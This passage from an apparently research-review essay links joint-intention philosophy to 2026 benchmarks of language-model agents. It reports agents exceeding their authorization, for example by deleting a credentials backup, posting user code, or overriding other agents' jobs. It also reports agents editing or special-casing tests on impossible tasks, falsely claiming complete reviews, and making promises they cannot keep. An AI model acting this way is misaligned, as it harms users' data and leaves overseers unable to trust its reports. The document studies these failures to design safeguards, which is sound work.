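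- Two people meet by accident, walk together very briefly and go their separate ways.
- An audience breaks into applause without any signal.
- Two fans of Ayn Rand sing together after each has told the other "no obligations".
- One person coerces another into taking part.
- Partners carry out ethnic cleansing.

Bratman thinks people share intentions to coordinate their actions and plans, and that holding each other to account often helps them do this. Someone who leaves without warning may surprise a partner, but in his view disappointing an expectation does not necessarily violate a right.

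The singers are a strong example against Gilbert because they have openly ruled out obligations and are still singing together. But the example counts more against a need for consent than against a need for notice. "No obligations" most naturally means that either singer may stop, which leaves open whether one may leave mid-song without giving a sign. Coercion is a better case against notice, since a person forced to take part hardly owes the other a warning before escaping.

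### Telling, giving notice and obtaining consent

A team has to settle something more specific than whether its members have obligations. Suppose the coding agent believes that the Friday deadline is impossible and wants to stop work. The team could make any of three demands on it:

| Demand | What the coding agent must do | What the demand forbids | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling afterwards | Report at some point that the deadline is impossible | Concealing this permanently | Levesque and colleagues; Jennings, for departures from the plan as well |
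| Giving notice | Announce that it is stopping before it stops | Leaving by surprise | Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, from what people said in surveys |
| Obtaining consent | Keep its commitment until the others agree | Leaving over an objection, or before the others have answered | Gilbert; Grosz and Hunsberger, through group decisions |

On Bratman's view, acting together does not by itself create any of these demands, though a promise could. In Singh's account, only the creditor can release the debtor from a commitment, a power that resembles consent but belongs to fewer people. The debtor can cancel its own commitment, but cancelling one already in force counts as a failure to comply. If the coding agent owes its work to the owner alone, the owner can release it without the other two agents' agreement.

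In the stalled release, requiring consent would have prevented the mistaken takeover. A duty to tell the others afterwards would not have, and a duty to give advance notice might not have either. The testing agent could have sent a message at two o'clock and installed the new version at ten past, but the release agent would not have read the message until three, too late to object.

Notice protects a teammate only if it leaves time for a reply. A team that requires notice must therefore decide how long an agent has to wait before acting and whether an unread message counts as notice. Ninety minutes would have been enough in this case, but the testing agent could not have known that.

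Gilbert's requirement does not cover every takeover either, because it applies to changes in what the parties have jointly committed to. If the team is jointly committed to the *release agent* installing the new version, the testing agent needs everyone's concurrence to install it instead. If the team is committed only to getting the tax right by Friday, the testing agent can argue that it is doing what the shared intention calls for. Gilbert also makes an exception for special understandings, so a team can agree beforehand that some substitutions need no further consent.

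### Withdrawal and violation in a deontic logic

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana (2026), in *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments*, use it to represent joint commitments as geometric shapes. A point stands for one agent's own commitment, a line joins two agents that are committed together, and a filled triangle joins three. In a configuration X, a group G is jointly committed to φ under this condition:

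```
X ⊨ D_G φ   iff   every member of G has a point in X, and φ is true
                  in every configuration that shares those points with X
```

In the main example, Alex invites Baldo and Carla to a party through a group chat. If Carla declines, she is committed to not coming, and the others can plan around that. If she never answers, she has no point in the configuration, so she has no commitment either way. If the three friends arrange everything in separate private chats, the configuration has three lines but no filled triangle, because each pair is committed but the group is not.

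Cignarale and Rincon Galeana represent change by having the agents restate their commitments, and any commitment an agent does not restate lapses. Suppose Carla has accepted and Baldo has said he will let the others know. If Baldo then decides not to come and tells nobody, his point remains, but no line connects it to the other two. If he stops answering, which Cignarale and Rincon Galeana call ghosting, his point disappears. The line between Alex and Carla remains in both cases.

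Cignarale and Rincon Galeana describe both endings as violations of Baldo's earlier joint commitment, but the new shape does not record a violation. Baldo could have dropped out of it in the same way if the others had happily excused him. The logic also assumes that agents are faithful to their commitments, and one axiom makes whatever a group is jointly committed to true. A joint commitment therefore cannot outlast a breach in this logic, whereas for Gilbert it does, which is why the others may object. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana leave unfaithful agents, permissions, prohibitions and one-sided commitments to future work, so the logic cannot yet directly express that Baldo owes Alex an answer.

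### What people expect of a partner who leaves

Gilbert holds that people who share an intention *understand* that they have these obligations, so it matters to her theory what ordinary people think. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar gave 214 American adults one of four short stories about two people walking side by side, one of whom suddenly peels off. The participants rated, from 0 to 6, how far the two were acting together and whether the one who left had to seek permission. These are the median ratings:

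| What the story described | Acting together | Had to seek permission |
|---|---|---|
| No sign that they were walking together | 1 | 0 |
| Slight signs | 2.5 | 0 |
| Walking, chatting and laughing together | 4 | 1 |
| An explicit exchange of promises | 4 | 3 |

Permission ratings rose clearly only when the walkers had made promises, and even then only to the middle of the scale. The difference between walkers who had promised and those who had only chatted fell just short of statistical significance. If permission were part of acting together, the ratings should have risen as soon as people saw the walk as shared.

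Gomez-Lavin and Rachar then gave the story with slight signs to 192 people and asked some of them about permission, some about notice and some about both. The median answer was 5 on whether the person leaving should notify the other and 1 on whether that person had to seek permission. The order of the questions mattered. When asked whether the walkers were acting together, people who had to think about permission first gave a median answer of 2, compared with 4 in every other group. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude that an obligation to give notice comes with acting together and an obligation to seek permission comes with promising.

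Part of the gap may come from the wording. Michael and Butterfill report Löhr's objection, from *Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action* (2022), that the permission question asked what the walker "has to" do, while the notice question asked what the walker "should" do. Someone can think people should vote in local elections without thinking they have to. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023) answered with new experiments. The objection does not affect the comparison between walking and promising, because the permission question was the same in all four stories.

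It is also uncertain whether people connect notice with *joint* action in particular. Michael and Butterfill point out that the signs of obligation in this research were as strong in minimal encounters as in clear cases of acting together. People may simply think it polite to say something before walking away from anyone. Notice and permission can also be hard to tell apart in practice, as Gomez-Lavin and Rachar acknowledge, because Gilbert does not require an explicit request for permission. Someone who says "I should get going" and then pauses may be both giving notice and asking permission.

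Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2024), in *Collective Action, Morality and Friendship*, report two further studies in which people saw obligations between partners even when the joint action was immoral. This conflicts with the intuition behind Bratman's example of ethnic cleansing but does not refute him, because he expects partners in such an enterprise to make claims on each other and denies that the claims are valid. Friendship made partners seem to be acting together more, but it did not change what participants thought the partners owed each other.

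Michael and Butterfill tested Gilbert's own example in three experiments, with 92, 91 and 63 participants. They changed the story so that Ned *and* Olive had each secretly decided to turn back. They compared this with a version in which the plan was unchanged and one in which Olive had set out alone and merely come across Ned. The second experiment replaced "our intention is to hike" with "we will walk", and the third was about two people playing five sets of tennis. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5, with these average results:

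| Experiment and question | Plan unchanged | Both secretly gave up | No joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, "our intention": is the statement accurate? | 4.56 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| Hill, "our intention": are they committed? | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| Hill, "we will": is the statement accurate? | 4.50 | 2.44 | 2.71 |
| Hill, "we will": are they committed? | 4.19 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Tennis: is the statement accurate? | 3.88 | 3.47 | – |
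| Tennis: are they committed? | 3.70 | 2.83 | – |

On Gilbert's view, two secret changes of mind should make no difference, so the first two columns should match. For the hikers, the columns differed widely, and people treated hikers who had both given up much like hikers who had never had a joint plan. The results for the tennis players were closer to Gilbert's prediction, since the drop in the ratings of the statement was not statistically significant, though the drop in commitment was. When asked about obligation, people gave similar answers whichever version they had read. Michael and Butterfill suggest that the word "obligation" may be too strong for a casual walk or game.

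The experiments do not rule out Gilbert's view that one party alone cannot end a shared intention, because in these stories both parties had given up. The low ratings for commitment also fit joint-intention theory, but Michael and Butterfill did not ask whether a hiker who has privately given up must still tell the other.

All these studies concern people who leave or give up, not people who stay and do more than their part. When a walker leaves, the other loses some company, but a testing agent that installs the new version interferes with work the release agent is still doing. People who would let a walker leave without permission might still expect a colleague to ask before taking over their job.

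## How often language-model agents exceed their task, and what they report

Language-model agents can fail by finishing the job and also doing something else, whereas walkers who leave and hikers who give up stop too early. Several groups of researchers measured this in 2026, mostly in tests with one agent and one user, who is the agent's principal. If both are committed to the result, they are a team of two, and anything extra the agent does raises the question of whether it had to tell the user.

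### One run in five

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done something its user had not authorized. From these they built AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks in ten areas such as travel, finance and software. Each task has a "contract" that specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and particular actions that the instruction does not authorize. In one task, the user wants the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent found the right fix, but in the process it posted the user's code to the forum from the user's account.

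Nothing in the test environment blocked the unauthorized actions, and no task required them. Zhang and colleagues ran every task on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses. (A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools.) The agent took at least one of the unauthorized actions in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rates for the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

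Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they finished their tasks, about the same rate as in the other runs. The rate was also nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. In 87 pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a tempting item next to the ones the user had mentioned (23.5%), than in response to malicious instructions planted in the environment (17.6%).

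The overall rate is hard to apply to everyday use. It doesn't count unauthorized actions that the contract did not list, but the tasks are all based on known failures, so ordinary work would probably give agents fewer opportunities to exceed their task.

### Whether asking the user helps

In 31.8% of the runs, the agent asked the user a question before completing the task. It exceeded its authorization in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area, the odds of exceeding authorization were still 40% lower in runs where the agent had asked (odds ratio 0.60, 95% CI 0.48 to 0.75).

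This does not prove that asking keeps agents within bounds. The agents chose when to ask, and whatever made them ask may also have made them careful. An obvious boundary, for example, can prompt a question and also makes a task easier to do properly. The adjustment accounts for a task's subject area but not for differences between tasks within it. Zhang and colleagues also counted any question asked before completion, even if it did not concern the unauthorized action or came after it.

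The user in these tests was also unusually helpful. Another language model played the part, using a near-script that listed the unauthorized actions and included instructions to refuse them. It always answered when the agent contacted it. Real users answer late, change their minds, or approve the tenth request without reading it. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real principals are needed before anyone treats the association as a benefit of asking. An experiment that made agents ask in a random half of the runs would also help. Even at face value, the figures leave one run in seven in which the agent asked and still went too far.

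### How much the wording matters

Spelling out the limits of a task can make a large difference to how often agents exceed them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless chores. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and a backup with the only copy of a live system's credentials. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four products they tested deleted the credentials.

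They wrote 76 tasks in two versions, identical except for a block of text that stated what the user consented to. The table shows how often Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, took an out-of-scope action with three different models:

| Model | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

This is good news for people who write instructions, but a test that states an agent's limits in the prompt no longer checks whether the agent can infer them. The 76 tasks probably exaggerate the effect. In the main benchmark of 500 tasks, where the wording, files and distractions also varied, stating the scope changed GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points.

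The harness mattered more across the roughly 7,500 runs. OpenHands, which stops to ask whether to continue, had rates from 0.2% to 4.5%, while the other three harnesses ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. All four harnesses completed 70% to 75% of their tasks, so OpenHands did not stay in scope by getting less done, although its figures exclude runs that timed out. Asking may explain the lower rates, but the harnesses also differ in other ways.

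Vague requests have a similar effect on agents that only look things up. A banking agent needs one tool call to report a balance, but it may also fetch the transaction history and card details. For *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 720 requests in eight areas with private data and determined the smallest set of tools each one needed. All seven models they tested called more tools than necessary, from 1.18 times the minimum for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Precise requests led to almost no extra calls, but vague versions of the same requests led to 2.7 times the minimum, even though they needed the same tools.

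They explain this with a calculation much like STEAM's rule for sending messages. Let θ be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the request needs a certain tool. Let c⁻ be the cost of leaving out a tool that it needs and c⁺ the cost of calling one that it does not. Calling the tool costs (1 − θ)·c⁺ on average and leaving it out costs θ·c⁻, so the agent should call it when

```
θ  >  c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺)
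```

If leaving out a needed tool is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. When a request is vague, many tools pass that threshold. This interpretation of the results may not describe what happens inside the models, but it suggests giving them estimates of the harm their actions could do. STEAM's designers supplied such estimates for the team, whereas a model that looks through private data may have no estimate of how much the intrusion harms its user.

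People judged 340 of the extra calls and considered 71.2% unwanted, 11.8% wanted and the rest neutral. For vague requests, the wanted share rose to 15.6%.

In OverAct, an exact list of permitted tools almost eliminated the excess, and the agents still called 95% of the tools they needed. However, someone has to know which tools belong on the list. When Zhang and colleagues added spare tools to it, the models used them roughly in proportion to their number. Telling agents to ask for clarification cut the excess to 1.09 times the minimum, but they then called only 74% of the tools they needed, partly because the test gave no credit for asking questions.

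The last measure, SelfAudit, needs no list. The agent justifies each planned call from the user's words, then deletes the calls it cannot justify. The table gives the results for moderate and vague requests. The last column shows the number of categories of personal data that unnecessary calls opened per request.

| Measure | Tools called, relative to the minimum | Needed tools called | Unneeded data categories |
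|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28 | 94% | 2.26 |
| Justify only | 2.42 | 96% | 2.46 |
| Delete only | 1.74 | 91% | 1.43 |
| Both steps | 1.68 | 89% | 1.29 |

Together, the justification and deletion steps reduced the unneeded data by 43%, almost entirely because of the deletions. Justification alone made agents reach for more data, as if having a reason gave them permission. A team that only requires its members to explain their extra actions could have the same problem.

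### Tempting shortcuts

The highest rates of overstepping come from tests that offer the agent an unauthorized shortcut. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with an authorized route that takes some effort and an unauthorized one that looks useful. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but can also search a manager's mailbox. Across 13 models and 25,207 runs, the models that completed at least 90% of their tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. The models that rarely overstepped finished far fewer tasks.

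The agents usually had an alternative, since at least one run succeeded without overstepping in 86.18% of the tasks analysed. However, a human reviewer who checked 20 tasks judged the authorized route feasible in only 70% of them. The study is a stress test and does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if agents overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs.

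A harness that separates planning from execution cut the rate at which one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, exceeded its authority from 61% to 8%. But among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that succeeded fell from 94% to 23%, and an agent that gets little done has fewer chances to exceed its authority.

### Tests with several agents

All of these tests involve one agent and one user, and Cao and colleagues name delegation between agents and shared memory as risks that their benchmark does not cover. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) has the test closest to the stalled release. Two agents share a system, and a written record assigns each its own resources, but the software lets either agent act on the other's. Under competitive pressure, some older models often interfered with the other agent's resources. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in none of 100 episodes.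 A permission check blocked the interference, but an agent could still set the other back by giving a false account of its own work.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each had their own user. In one of its four environments, 4 to 16 researchers each give their own agent a list of computing jobs, with a shared budget too small for all the jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs, without agreement or notice, 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Claude Sonnet 5 did this 0.59 times per episode, and Claude Opus 5 never did.

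Episodes with such interference usually produced more value overall than episodes of the same scenario without it. So the group may gain when agents override one another, while the users whose jobs disappear are neither consulted nor told why. Inaction was also a problem in larger groups. As groups grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

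Joint-intention theory would impose no duty to inform in either study, because Kanchi's agents compete and those of Paliskara and colleagues have no built-in common goal. The results show how models treat agents that share their resources but aren't on their team. The same models might treat teammates better or worse.

Two other studies look at agents with assigned roles. In *Mind Your Own Role* (2026), most of the overstepping came from a small subset of the roles, so a designer could concentrate checks on those. *TeamBench* (2026) compares roles that exist only in an agent's instructions with roles that the software enforces. It reports that agents assigned to verify others' work approve too much of it, so a team with a verifier may still miss an agent that oversteps its role.

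### Which of these actions trigger the duty

The agents' actions can be sorted into the four ways of acting alone, but only by type of action, because none of these studies recorded whether an agent believed its goal was finished.

| Way of acting alone | Examples | Does the duty to inform apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping without telling anyone | Tests of unauthorized actions do not count this | Yes, if the agent believes the goal is finished |
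| Changing the agreed plan | Taking a forbidden shortcut to the result the user wants | No, while the goal still seems open and possible |
| Taking over another member's part | Deleting emails when the user asked only for suggestions | No, while the goal still seems open and possible |
| Adding work that nobody asked for | Posting on a forum, deleting a backup, fetching card details | No, unless the task is already done; the agent must then report that it is done |

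Most of the behaviour these benchmarks count is in the last row, and almost none of it triggers the duty. The main exception is an agent that keeps working after it finishes the task. Cao and colleagues have a category for agents that continue or replan beyond a task's intended end. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 15.3% of runs, and overstepped in some way in 57.1%. Even if it believed the task was finished every time it continued, those runs are only about a quarter of the ones in which it overstepped. In them, as in the address-form example, it would owe the user only a report that the task was done.

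### Tasks that cannot be done

The duty applies most clearly when an agent learns that its task is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such tasks by altering the automatic tests in existing programming benchmarks. For example, an altered test might require a prime-checking function to report that 7 is not prime. The instructions gave the written specification priority over the tests and told agents to stop and explain the fault if they found a faulty test. Any agent that passed the tests had therefore violated the specification.

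On large software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which one test's expected result had been altered and 54% of those in which the tests contradicted each other. Its methods included editing the tests and writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. On short, self-contained problems with one altered result, it passed 2.9%.

In the main experiment, an agent that stopped was told that its tests had failed and had to try again. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by submitting a fixed phrase that flagged the task for a human, the pass rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. It changed much less for Claude Opus 4.1. These are 2025 models, but the result suggests that some agents will report an impossible task if they have an accepted way to do so, and will otherwise keep looking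 for a way to pass.

Other agents do not notice that a task is impossible. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that several models had solved and removed the tools that every successful run had used, which left 1,036 impossible tasks. They told nine models to judge first whether the task was feasible and to answer "STOP" if it was not. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead least often, in 23.5% of cases, and Qwen3.5-9B most often, in 73.9%.

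The duty to inform depends on what the agent believes, so an agent that goes ahead because it sees no problem has not violated it. An agent that sees the fault and rewrites the test to make it pass, however, is concealing something it has to report. A stricter reporting rule might change the second agent's behaviour but would do nothing for the first, which needs help recognising the problem. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate of wrongly going ahead from 54.6% to 17.5%.

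### Whether completion reports are true

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied tasks that agents could complete. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, all small enough for the model to take in at once, and to say how they had gone about it. A file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The incomplete reviews ended in three ways:

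| What the agent reported | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| That it had reviewed everything | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 27.5% |
| That the review was incomplete | 19.6% |

Misleading reports (the first two rows combined) accompanied 59% of incomplete reviews by Claude Opus 5 and 96% of those by GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

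An agent that falsely claims to have done a complete review violates the duty to inform if it is lying, but not if it believes the claim. Smyth and colleagues deliberately avoid judging intent, so their figures don't distinguish the two cases. The user can't tell them apart either.

Delegation makes the reports harder to rely on. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents, the agents read more of the files. But depending on the model, the agents did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges Opus 5 can pass on its subagents' claims without verifying them.

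Training has not yet solved the problem. OpenAI reported reducing o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

False reports are also common when an agent tries to change something and fails. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims with the state of the system afterwards. On a set of tasks with personal apps, false claims of success accounted for 75.8% of the failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%.

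### Promises to report later

A promise such as "I'll tell you when the tests finish" commits an agent to informing someone, but many chat assistants cannot keep it because they run only when the user writes to them. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out. Wei and colleagues tested whether models keep track of who has released them from a promise after making it, whereas an empty commitment fails as soon as the agent makes it. It also violates joint-intention theory's assumption that team members can always reach mutual belief eventually.

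Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services to four small open models that had no tools available. The models promised something they could not do in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in another 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. The program that classified the replies wrongly counted some as failures, but the rate was still at least 31.5% after correcting for this. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies and usually said that it could not do what the user asked, though it graded its own replies.

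When the small models did have a scheduling tool, 7.6% of the promises that needed it still came without a call to the tool, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Feasible requests refused, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
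| Tell the model when it runs and what it can remember | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also tell it to use the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite the faulty ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting the reply works best, but it only removes the promise. The user learns that no reminder is coming, and the agent still doesn't use the scheduler.

Agents that work together also break promises they could have kept. In *CooperBench* (2026), coding agents working as teammates did not coordinate better just because they could communicate. They told each other their plans, then failed to follow through or to anticipate what their partners were doing.

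## Turning the duty into a rule for language-model agents

Joint-intention theory makes the duty to inform depend on what a member believes and wants, and both are hard to establish for a language-model agent. Researchers who checked agents' reports of completed work could not tell lies from mistakes. An agent may also start each session with only written notes from the last one, so it is unclear whether its beliefs and goals, if it has them, last as long as the job. A rule for such agents therefore has to be based on what people and other programs can check.

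| What the theory relies on | What can stand in for it |
|---|---|
| A member believes that the goal is finished | An observable event, such as a test result, a failed request or an order to stop |
| The member keeps the goal of informing the others | An open entry with a time limit, and software that resends the message until the entry closes |
| The team mutually believes that the goal is finished | A shared record that every affected member has acknowledged |

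With these substitutes, a designer can leave open whether the agent really believes anything. The entries resemble commitments in Singh's account, which bind an agent regardless of its mental state.

But a record can become outdated, as *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* warns. The shop's record might still list "install by Friday" long after the owner has lost interest. A useful record therefore has to show the current state of each commitment and what changed it.

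### The life of a recorded commitment

A design that draws on both joint intentions and social commitments comes from Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*. One agent, the delegator, asks another, the delegatee, for an outcome. The entry for this request lists the scope, permissions, budget and timing, the condition for starting and the test for completion. It is always in one of nine states:

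| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Requested | The delegator has asked; the delegatee owes nothing yet |
| Agreed | The delegatee has accepted |
| Detached | The starting condition holds, so the work is now due |
| Executing | The delegatee has reported that it has started |
| Discharged | The delegator has checked the result against the agreed test |
| Violated | The delegator has verified that a due result is missing or that someone broke an agreed limit |
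| Cancelled | The delegator ended the commitment before verified completion |
| Released | The delegator excused the delegatee, with no violation recorded |
| Expired | Time ran out with the matter unresolved |

As in Smith and Cohen's account of requests, the delegator has the first obligation, because it must monitor the work from the moment it makes the request. The delegatee reports its start, progress and problems, then submits evidence of the result. The commitment is discharged only when the delegator has checked the evidence and found it sufficient. Until then the entry stays open, but insufficient evidence is not yet a violation. An agent that delegates part of its work remains responsible to whoever assigned it the work.

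The software also checks each action against the state and terms of the commitment. It would not let the release agent begin an installation that the agent had not yet accepted. A change to the terms takes effect only once both parties agree to it.

Nguyen and colleagues tested teams of sixteen agents on Claw-Eval, a set of office-style tasks with deliberate tool failures, and split the tools so that no agent could finish a task alone. With GPT-5.4, the mechanism scored 72.8, against 66.5 for the best of ten rival systems. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, the scores were 63.0 and 44.3. The GPT-5.4 agents reported every failure and changed course after 99% of them, and 67% of those changes worked. GPTSwarm, a rival system, reported 95% of failures and changed course about as often, but only 33% of its changes worked. Most of the systems already told their teammates about failures and differed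 much more in what they did next, so a duty to inform would probably have added little on its own.

These results do not show whether the mechanism keeps agents within their roles. Each agent had only its own tools and permissions, so it could not take over a teammate's part, whereas the testing agent in the shop has a password for the live site. The failures were also explicit signals, such as timeouts and refused requests, which an agent may report more readily than a shortcut it took itself.

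### Credit only with evidence

How well the delegator can check the work depends on the evidence available. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter form of bookkeeping called iCORE. It keeps one graph of what the agents observably did, such as messages, tool calls and files, and another of what work remains and who has it. A map between the graphs links every change in the state of the work to the action that caused it and the evidence for it.

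A task in iCORE can be open, ready, blocked, closed, submitted, accepted, rejected or invalid. "Closed" means only that the agent has finished executing the task, but the task counts toward the result once a validator accepts it. If the testing agent ran only the tax tests and submitted a "pass", a validator that required the output of every test would reject the task.

The software scores the state of the record as follows:

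```
soundness  =  weight of the tasks whose claims all have valid evidence
              ÷  weight of all the tasks under evaluation
```

If the record starts with a score of 1 and every update passes the checks, the score stays at 1. Agents cannot improve the score by quietly dropping a hard task, because they must also provide evidence to exclude a task.

The main comparison was with a monitor that saw the same full record but never intervened. In controlled runs, intervening raised iCORE's own measure of quality by 11.5% and performance on the final task by 15.1%. With real language models, the gains were 26.4% and 31.0%. Both monitors had the same information, so the gains came from acting on it. But the analysis assumes fully cooperative agents with no strategy of their own, so the results do not show how well iCORE would handle an agent that fabricates evidence. An honest record can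 also support a wrong answer if the validator is poor.

iCORE has a large gap as a limit on roles. It restricts what the team's record may count as done, but it does not prevent agents from attempting actions outside their roles. If the testing agent installs the new version without authority, iCORE can keep the installation from counting as done in the record, but the live site has still changed.

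iCORE's other criterion may even encourage a takeover, because it treats an assignment as defective when another feasible agent would do noticeably better. Applied to the stalled release, this could favour giving the installation to the idle testing agent. A designer who wants roles to limit authority must define "feasible" so that it excludes agents without permission.

### Kept promises and the wrong worker

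Agents can also keep every promise they make to each other and still do something nobody authorized. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows this clearly in an experiment with pairs of agents in the video game Minecraft.

In their main example, agent A sees an order for a crafting table, but only agent B can see which of them the task assigns to make it. Either could do it. Zhu and colleagues say that such an assignment represents responsibilities that can come from authorization or ownership. Agent A proposes both halves of the work, its own and B's. If A is to hand over planks and B is to craft, A owes B the planks, and B owes A a finished table in the right chest once B has verifiably received them. The software checks the agents' inventories to see whether each has delivered, and it answers two separate questions:

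```
fulfilled   =  handover verified  ∧  promised outcome reached
successful  =  actions ran correctly  ∧  ordered outcome reached
               ∧  the assigned agents did the work
```

Explicit commitments required little text. Agents that exchanged them in a compact code succeeded in all 768 trials. Agents that used the same DeepSeek model but talked in ordinary language succeeded in 766 and generated 2.8 times as much text.

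The more important test concerned which agent was supposed to craft the product. When B's feedback about this was correct, the pairs succeeded in 419 of 480 trials. When the researchers substituted the wrong feedback, the agents formed 403 commitments, fulfilled all of them and delivered the product to its destination, but none of the 480 trials succeeded because the wrong agent had done the crafting.

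Zhu and colleagues planted the wrong assignment, so their result does not show how often agents would choose a wrong one themselves. They also tested only pairs of agents, in an unchanging world with reliable messages. But checking the promises agents make to each other does not establish whether they were entitled to make them, and a team needs an outside standard to judge that.

### What developers ask of their models

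OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, and these documents could supply part of that standard. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI issued the current version of its Model Spec, with clearer guidance on authorization, on 29 October 2026.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports two examples of limits on what an agent may do alone. In the first, before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose limits to the user, here $4,000 and twenty-four hours. It must then never exceed them, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. The model therefore cannot justify an extra step on the grounds that it serves the shared goal, which is the reasoning that leads a committed team member to take over a colleague's job. In the second example, an agent that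 may pay a supplier's invoices under $5,000 without asking must stop if the supplier's bank details change.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, compares the new version with the old one and picks out several further points. A model should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. It should flag disagreements and any sign that human oversight has broken down. It may help users reconsider a decision, but it may not treat its prediction of what they will decide as their actual decision.

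OpenAI also moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from "root" level, which no user can override, to "user" level, where a user can explicitly switch it off. One part stays at root level. A model must treat its side effects as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

For teams of agents, the ranking of instructions matters most. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts the company's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. thezvi finds this order fundamentally unchanged in the new version. Messages from models and tools have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it, so a "go ahead" from the release agent does not by itself authorize another agent to act.

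The surrounding software labels each message, and the "user" label is also a catch-all for other data. If the shop's software forwards the release agent's messages under that label, the testing agent may obey them as if the owner had written them.

Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a Claude model that disagrees with a task should raise its concerns, propose an alternative, ask for further authorization or decline. It should not help other AI systems, including copies of itself, behave unsafely. Lawfare points out that Anthropic ranks Claude's principals and keeps the final authority for itself, but says little about what this means for developers and users. A rule requiring an agent to "inform the principal" therefore has to specify which person to inform, which for the tax correction is the owner.

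These documents describe the companies' aims. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. A team that relies on this guidance still needs software to enforce it.

### A candidate rule

The following rule combines the duty to inform with group decisions and with limits that the principal sets. The combination is untested.

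1. An agent must report when it has evidence that the goal, or a step of the agreed plan, is achieved, impossible, no longer wanted or no longer authorized. It must also report when it is about to do something that the record does not assign to it, or to depart from the plan in its own step.
2. The report goes to every member whose work it affects. It also goes to the principal if it concerns the whole goal or an action beyond what the principal has authorized. It stays open until each recipient has acknowledged it.
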